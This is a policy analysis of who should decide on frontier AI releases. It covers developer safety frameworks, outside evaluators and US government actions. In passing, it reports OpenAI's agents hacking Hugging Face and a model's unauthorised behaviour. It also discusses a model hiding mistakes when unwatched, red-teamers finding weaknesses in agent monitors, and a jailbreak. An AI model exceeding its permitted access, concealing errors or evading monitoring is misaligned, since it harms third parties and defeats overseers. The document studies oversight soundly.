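The fullest comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work or have worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores.

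The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For risk governance, which includes decision-making, the median was 20%. The scores of the four companies described above differ a good deal:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% | At least 50% |
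| Committee of managers dedicated to risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Risk committee on the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 49% | 35% | 25% | 12% |

Most companies did fairly well on procedures for deciding whether to proceed, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on giving anyone the job of challenging that decision. Seven scored 10% or less for having people who can push back against management, and seven had no internal audit of AI risk.

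Commitments to stop are also weaker than they first appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine companies whose policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing, so a company with a halting condition can still let its executives decide whether the condition applies. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a release broke the rules.

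These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so they would underrate a careful company with a short framework and overrate one that ignored a detailed framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. The researchers also set a deliberately demanding standard, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Still, a company that copied the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%, nearly four times the median. Most companies could therefore commit to much stronger checks without inventing new ones.

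Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The new thresholds may have been better thought out, but xAI did not clearly justify weakening its commitments, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something or changed the thresholds to accommodate Grok 4.

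### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it published version 3 of its policy, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if those safeguards were missing. The new version does not require Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The previous rules required the board to approve such a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

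Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained the change publicly at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their commitments.

A pause does protect the public less when rivals will soon release similar models. But the argument assumes that the other companies would not respond to a pause, and a pause by a leading developer might persuade some of them, or a government, to slow down too. The new policy also removes the obligation to pause when it is most needed, since a company in a close race is under more pressure to neglect safety than one that is far ahead and can wait more easily. If the leading US companies are as close together as Amodei estimates,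 the condition for a mandatory pause may rarely be met.

The earlier policy was also not quite as firm as it sounded. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the company decided to halt the rollout, as its framework provides.

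This is good evidence that a developer's staff can find a problem before the public is exposed to it, and that executives will sometimes give up a launch because of it. The people closest to the model saw the danger first, and the company acted without waiting for anyone's permission, as supporters of letting the developer decide would predict.

But OpenAI made this decision only two months after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, when another incident could have hurt the company far more than a late product. The decision therefore shows how OpenAI behaves when many people are watching it. Before the hack, executives had reportedly put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring.

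### Anthropic's pause in November

CyberScoop reported that when Amodei announced the pause in general releases over inadequate misuse classifiers on 30 November, he also said Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one model. The company limited the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Anthropic separately moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic may extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

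Anthropic took these steps after removing its pledge to pause, which shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule. It had also held back Mythos earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the four-month wait for stronger cyber safeguards had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a loss that a company interested only in sales would have tried to avoid. In the same month, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes. The delay gave defenders a few months to prepare, but it could only briefly keep the capability from others.

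It is harder to judge how much the November decisions set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the work counts as ready. It also points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

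An October filing gives some independent reason to think the training delay was real. In it, Anthropic had already told investors, before selling shares, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences. The evaluators now working inside the company may also be able to confirm what it did. But neither would settle whether six weeks was long enough, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready.

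It is also unclear how firmly the November changes bind Anthropic. The 14-day wait before new models help with research is only a trial. It exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes them into its policy, it can probably abandon them without breaking the California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

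### How commercial interest changes the limit

The main objection to leaving the decision with developers is that they earn money from releases while other people bear much of the risk. The release threshold from earlier shows how this can matter even if everyone in the company is honest. Suppose society's losses are those of the earlier example, with L = 99G and a limit of 1%. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage from a wrong release but would bear the whole cost of a delay, its own limit becomes

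G / (G + 9.9G) ≈ 9.2%.

Competition can raise the limit further. If losing customers to rivals during the delay would double the delay's cost to the company, the limit becomes 2G / (2G + 9.9G), or about 17%. An executive who considered only the company's accounts would then release a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, although society's limit is 1%.

Companies don't collect all the benefits of their models either. If the company lost only a tenth of what society lost from a delay, its limit would return to 1%. For minor harms, its interests may therefore be close enough to the public's. The gap is likely to be much wider for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and its owners lose nothing from any damage beyond that amount.

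Some frameworks let a developer's standard depend on what its competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a capability that rivals already offer might not count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility because fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

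Each of these comparisons can be sensible for a single release and still lead to a bad result over time. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the other did last time. After ten steps, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰), although neither company made a large change. An outside limit that does not change with the competitors' behaviour would prevent this.

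In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the objection, warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens the risks of AI. His answer is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them.

### Reputation, liability and internal checks

The race to the top depends largely on reputation. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Because skilled researchers are scarce, competition for them could plausibly lead a company to take safety more seriously than its short-term profits would suggest.

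The mechanism has weaknesses. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to fit in, giving other companies a false idea of how much those practices matter. He also thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low, in which case rivals could copy it and still be unsafe. Amodei concedes that although a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads the field, being ahead also speeds the field up.

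Reputation also depends on what people can see, and different people want different things. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors, according to Nolan. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement of the November delay, which suggests that investors may not punish a short pause. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic was joining MSCI's share indexes that day, which forced funds that track them to buy.

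Liability gives a company a reason to take care even when nobody is watching, if victims can later trace the harm to its model and prove that the company was careless. That may be difficult after a cyberattack, and impossible if the attackers hide which model they used. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised from its share sale. Amodei does not think liability is enough to ensure safety, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of him, agrees.

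Internal checks can work before any harm occurs, so they may be the most useful of the three. OpenAI's board committee can stop a release, and under version 2.2, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. But a committee can only act on dangers it knows about, and employees may hesitate to speak up after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Executives also control much of the information that reaches the board. A company could reduce this problem by letting the staff who write a safety assessment send it directly to the board, including any objections their managers rejected.

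These restraints make it more likely that a developer will stop when it sees a serious danger, and there is little reason to take away its power to stop. A company usually loses money by holding a model back, so its decision to wait deserves more trust than its decision to go ahead. The company can still be wrong or have mixed motives. A delay also deprives users of a useful product, but another developer can often supply something similar.

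A developer's decision to release a dangerous model needs more support from outside the company, because the company gains from the release and the people who may be harmed have not agreed to it. Amodei has come to a similar view about his own industry. According to Business Today, he considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards for every frontier developer.

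## Should independent evaluators have a say?

An outside evaluator can check a developer's safety claims without profiting from the release. Other outsiders cannot do this well because companies keep much of the evidence secret. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this evidence could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them share their conclusions. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements of this kind with several organisations. Neither company has announced that any of these organisations can delay or stop a release.

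### What outsiders have found

An outside evaluator will sometimes publicly disagree with a developer, as METR has with Anthropic. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that particular dangers are low, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI systems that carry out AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

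METR said that Anthropic had not made its case, but did not claim that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's own staff could have reached the same view, but publishing it would have meant criticising their employer.

Outsiders have also found faults in the companies' defences. METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. If one or two people can find such problems in three weeks, the companies' own checks are probably missing others.

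How much outsiders find depends on what the company shows them. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

### Why the finished model is too late to start

Outside testing has usually happened shortly before a release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, wants outsiders to examine the training as well, and its *Scheming research* lists an essay titled *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*.

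Apollo's new project at OpenAI illustrates what outsiders can learn this way. It will assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model secretly working against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them in full. In short, they are:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
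4. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

Tests on a finished model can provide evidence for the claim about strong tests, but much less evidence about the others. Suppose training rewarded a model whenever it hid a mistake. The model may have learned to hide mistakes only when nobody seems to be checking, and so would behave well in a test. The training records could still show what it was rewarded for.

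A model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. METR had warned of this risk in January 2025 in a post called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. In May 2026 it tried an exercise designed to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

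By the time a late test finds a serious problem, the company has paid for the training and may have promised customers a release date. An earlier warning is easier to act on. But developers often change a model after outside evaluators have examined it, so the evaluators would still have to test the version that the public will use.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has given METR the broadest access of any evaluator at either company. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to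 share information with them as they would with a colleague. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can insist on removing information in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information.

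Anthropic is developing three levels of access for independent evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will get less information but can publish on similar terms. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

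Anthropic's agreement with Accenture involves far more money. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The companies had not yet worked out many of the details when Anthropic announced the agreement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is consistent with giving evaluators no authority over releases.

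### OpenAI's assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. The four assessors each have a particular task and can see some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They can examine selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as versions saved at different stages of training, relevant training data, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another test of the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that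 OpenAI performs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Critics think these terms make it too hard to learn what OpenAI's staff know. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the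 relationships over time.

The approval rule is a serious weakness because an assessor often needs to hear about problems that managers did not think to mention. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, a worried employee might reasonably decide not to contact Apollo if OpenAI would find out.

Apollo also faces restrictions on using what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

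| Evaluator | Access | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR takes no compensation | METR decides, apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Anthropic has to approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unsettled when announced | Joint investment; any fees are unclear | More limited than METR's |
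| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Unclear | Apollo decides, apart from redactions and limits on using staff interviews |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Unclear | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from one large training run | METR takes no compensation | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
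| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's late-stage alignment tests | Unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table. OpenAI's narrower tasks have one advantage, since a precise claim is easier to check than a whole company. But METR's team at Anthropic is more likely to come across a danger that nobody asked it to look for.

### The dispute over publication

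None of these evaluators can stop a release, so their influence depends largely on what they can tell the public. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

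Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

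The replies are consistent with much of the report. Anthropic did want approval rights over some evaluators, and SecureBio's terms include them. The negotiations seem to have moved quickly, since one source said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms. *Reuters* had also seen a contract that could stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

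The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of danger. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, competitors would like to know how the design works, and the public needs to know about the risk. METR has the right to object publicly to a redaction, which would warn readers that something may be missing, but they still could not tell whether the removed material would have changed the conclusion. A second evaluator with access to the full report could tell them whether the published version is misleading.

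Companies can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern is sensible for an organisation that wants to investigate future incidents, and it shows how a company can affect what an evaluator writes without making any threat.

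### Who pays and who chooses

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the companies whose models it evaluates. Its *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so its finances could withstand losing a company's goodwill. But it would have much less to study without the companies' cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told *Reuters* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

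Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but he thinks its work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the technology. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A joint investment programme does not necessarily break that rule, but it gives Accenture something to lose if the relationship sours.

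Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR could not meet the standard of independence that the law sets for accountants. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether we would trust an environmental watchdog with similar links to BP and Shell. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the Forum's own independence standard misses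 recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers when it checks employment, and cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

This is good evidence of potential conflicts, but it does not show that an evaluator has softened a finding because of one. METR has criticized Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that it does not simply approve whatever its contacts produce. It is unclear which way the funding would bias evaluators, since many of the charities Bak-Coleman describes give money because they fear an AI catastrophe and might prefer an evaluator who finds danger. But he is right that the public has to be able to trust evaluators, and that good intentions are not enough to earn that trust. METR applies a similar test to itself, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in its assessment.

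Who pays for an evaluation also doesn't determine who picks the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If the company must commit to one in advance, the chance of a mistaken all-clear is 20%. If it can ask all three privately and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A company could reduce this risk by announcing every evaluation before it starts, and an outside body could reduce it further by assigning the evaluators.

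### Too few people

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic. METR's embedded team has six people, while Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work in November alone. Apollo's project at OpenAI amounts to two years of work for one person. Teams of this size can investigate a few important claims but cannot follow every training run and product change at a company that releases several models a year.

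METR works at both companies, which saves other evaluators from building the same expertise, but a blind spot at METR could affect the assessment of two leading developers. To protect confidential information, Anthropic has walled off the embedded team even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects, so METR cannot easily move its experts to where they would be most useful.

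A large consulting firm like Accenture can hire many more people than non-profits can, but non-profits currently have more experience testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. Governments also employ specialist testers, whose salaries don't depend on a developer. For now, evaluators with limited time would probably do the most good by checking the few claims that a release most depends on.

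### From promises to legal duties

Evaluators' access still depends mostly on the companies' promises. In late September, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement whose four safety measures include independent evaluation. According to *Reuters*, the Accord does not specify how to conduct the evaluations. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

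On 3 December the White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set some dates, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. They will also announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
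- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

Whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date is easy to verify. But none of these dates is a deadline for publishing the auditor's findings, and a company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor who sees very little. OpenAI has already linked its four new assessments to its commitments under the Accord.

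Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and a newer version in November, so an annual audit could easily miss the entire time that a model was the company's latest.

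Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would as proposed have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. This could make it harder for a careless auditor to keep finding clients, though enrolment alone would not prove competence.

An early version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but if several certifiers competed for business, a developer could choose the most lenient one. Amodei's objection to treating compliance with legislation as a defence seems even stronger against a private certificate.

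### Reporting a risk or accepting it

Independent evaluators could report only what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, or they could also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Their independence makes their findings more credible, but it does not entitle them to accept risk for other people, any more than expertise entitles an engineer to do so.

The two board members in the earlier example both accept a 3% estimate of the risk, but one has a limit of 1% and the other 10%. An evaluator who reports 3%, with an honest account of the uncertainty, helps them both. If she adds that the risk is acceptable, she sides with the member whose limit is 10% on a question of values. She may have thought about that question more carefully than either of them, but the public did not choose her, and in most current arrangements the developer chooses the evaluator.

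The argument for letting an evaluator do more than report test results is that the developer could otherwise choose its risk limit after seeing them. This is a real danger because companies write little in their safety frameworks about how much risk they would tolerate. An evaluator can address it by asking the company to state its limit before testing begins, then reporting whether the evidence shows that the model meets it. Likewise, financial auditors judge whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules without telling investors whether to buy its shares. METR took a similar approach when it judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's own conclusion.

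Evaluators can still say whether they would release the model, if they clearly label this as advice, because they may have seen evidence that nobody else outside the company has. They should also list what they did not test, as Apollo plans to do, so that the company cannot present a narrow favourable result as general approval.

The case for giving evaluators a veto is stronger when an assessment is incomplete. If a developer has withheld important records or changed the model since the tests, an evaluator could refuse to certify that the assessment is finished, and the release would wait until it was. This needs only a technical judgement, and it would remove any advantage of handing over records late. The evaluator would need a deadline once it had the evidence, or a staff shortage could delay the release indefinitely. It would also need protection from dismissal, so that a company couldn't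 escape the veto by ending the evaluator's access.

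## Should a government decide?

Only a government can impose the legally enforceable standards that Amodei wants. The US government influenced several releases in 2026, mostly through private letters, requests and a framework it has not published. The European Union (EU) has written its powers into law.

### The case for public authority

A developer and its customers choose to deal with each other, but much of the possible harm from releasing a model falls on other people. The victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, for example, cannot bargain with the developer beforehand and may be unable to sue it afterwards. A government can act on their behalf before the harm occurs.

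A government can also bind every developer within its jurisdiction. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because less careful rivals would carry on, and a rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that problem. Some people in the industry say they want such a rule. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations and that no lab should decide alone. But Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, which quotes him, argues that large companies gain legitimacy from working with the state and can use the arrangement to keep out competitors.

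Voters can remove a government that accepts too much or too little risk, but not a company's executives. Elections are a limited check, however, because people vote on many issues at once and cannot judge decisions they never hear about. Foreigners have no vote. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, some European lawmakers called its power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The US government also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model.

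### Approval regulation

The strictest form of public control is approval regulation, under which a developer may not release a product until a public authority permits it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether it would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as combining a minimum set of experiments with a licence that depends at least partly on the results.

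Approval regulation gives a company a strong reason to produce good evidence, because the company cannot sell anything without it. It also puts the burden of proof on the company in advance, which makes that burden less likely to shift to the objectors, as it did before the Challenger launch. The check comes before release, which matters most for models whose weights are published.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless found four ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit:

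- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and someone has to decide which changes need a new licence.
- **Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms,** because they have never happened.
- **The harm can spread** well beyond the people who use the product.
- **Many organisations share the work.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build a product with it, so it is unclear whose conduct the licence should cover.

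They conclude that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, but that regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing. This seems right. The objections are strongest against requiring a licence for every version of every model. If developers needed a licence only to publish the weights of the most capable models, some of these objections would not apply, because the product would be a fixed file and the developer would need permission only once.

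A regulator's own incentives can also distort its decisions. People blame an agency for a disaster it allowed, but seldom notice the benefits they missed while it deliberated. In the earlier example, a wrong release was 99 times as bad for society as a wrong delay, so the limit was 1%. If an agency took the full blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the blame for a delay, its limit would be

0.1G / (0.1G + 99G) ≈ 0.1%.

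It would then withhold a model with a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, even though releasing it would be better for society. The company in the earlier example erred toward release by about the same factor.

Approval before sale would also miss harm done during testing, as in the Hugging Face hack. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that risk increasingly comes from many agents working together and sharing tools and data, which officials would not see if they reviewed one model at a time.

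### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a voluntary process within 60 days:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability.
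2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order, by its own terms, does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. It also gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold back American companies in competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm also notes that the order mentions no consequences for a company that declines to take part.

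The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Just Security points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could instead be too weak, because some developers may refuse to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Because the tests measure hacking ability, the process might not cover a model whose only danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

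### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of them removed, to a smaller group. Anthropic disabled both for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

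According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

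The administration gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Today, citing The Information, reported that an official claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerabilities. The official also said there was no plan to impose such controls on other companies.

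Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government has published neither the directive nor its evidence. If Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented little harm, since attackers could have used GPT-5.5 instead. But Anthropic had an interest in making the comparison, and it conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. The government might also have had intelligence it could not share in a letter.

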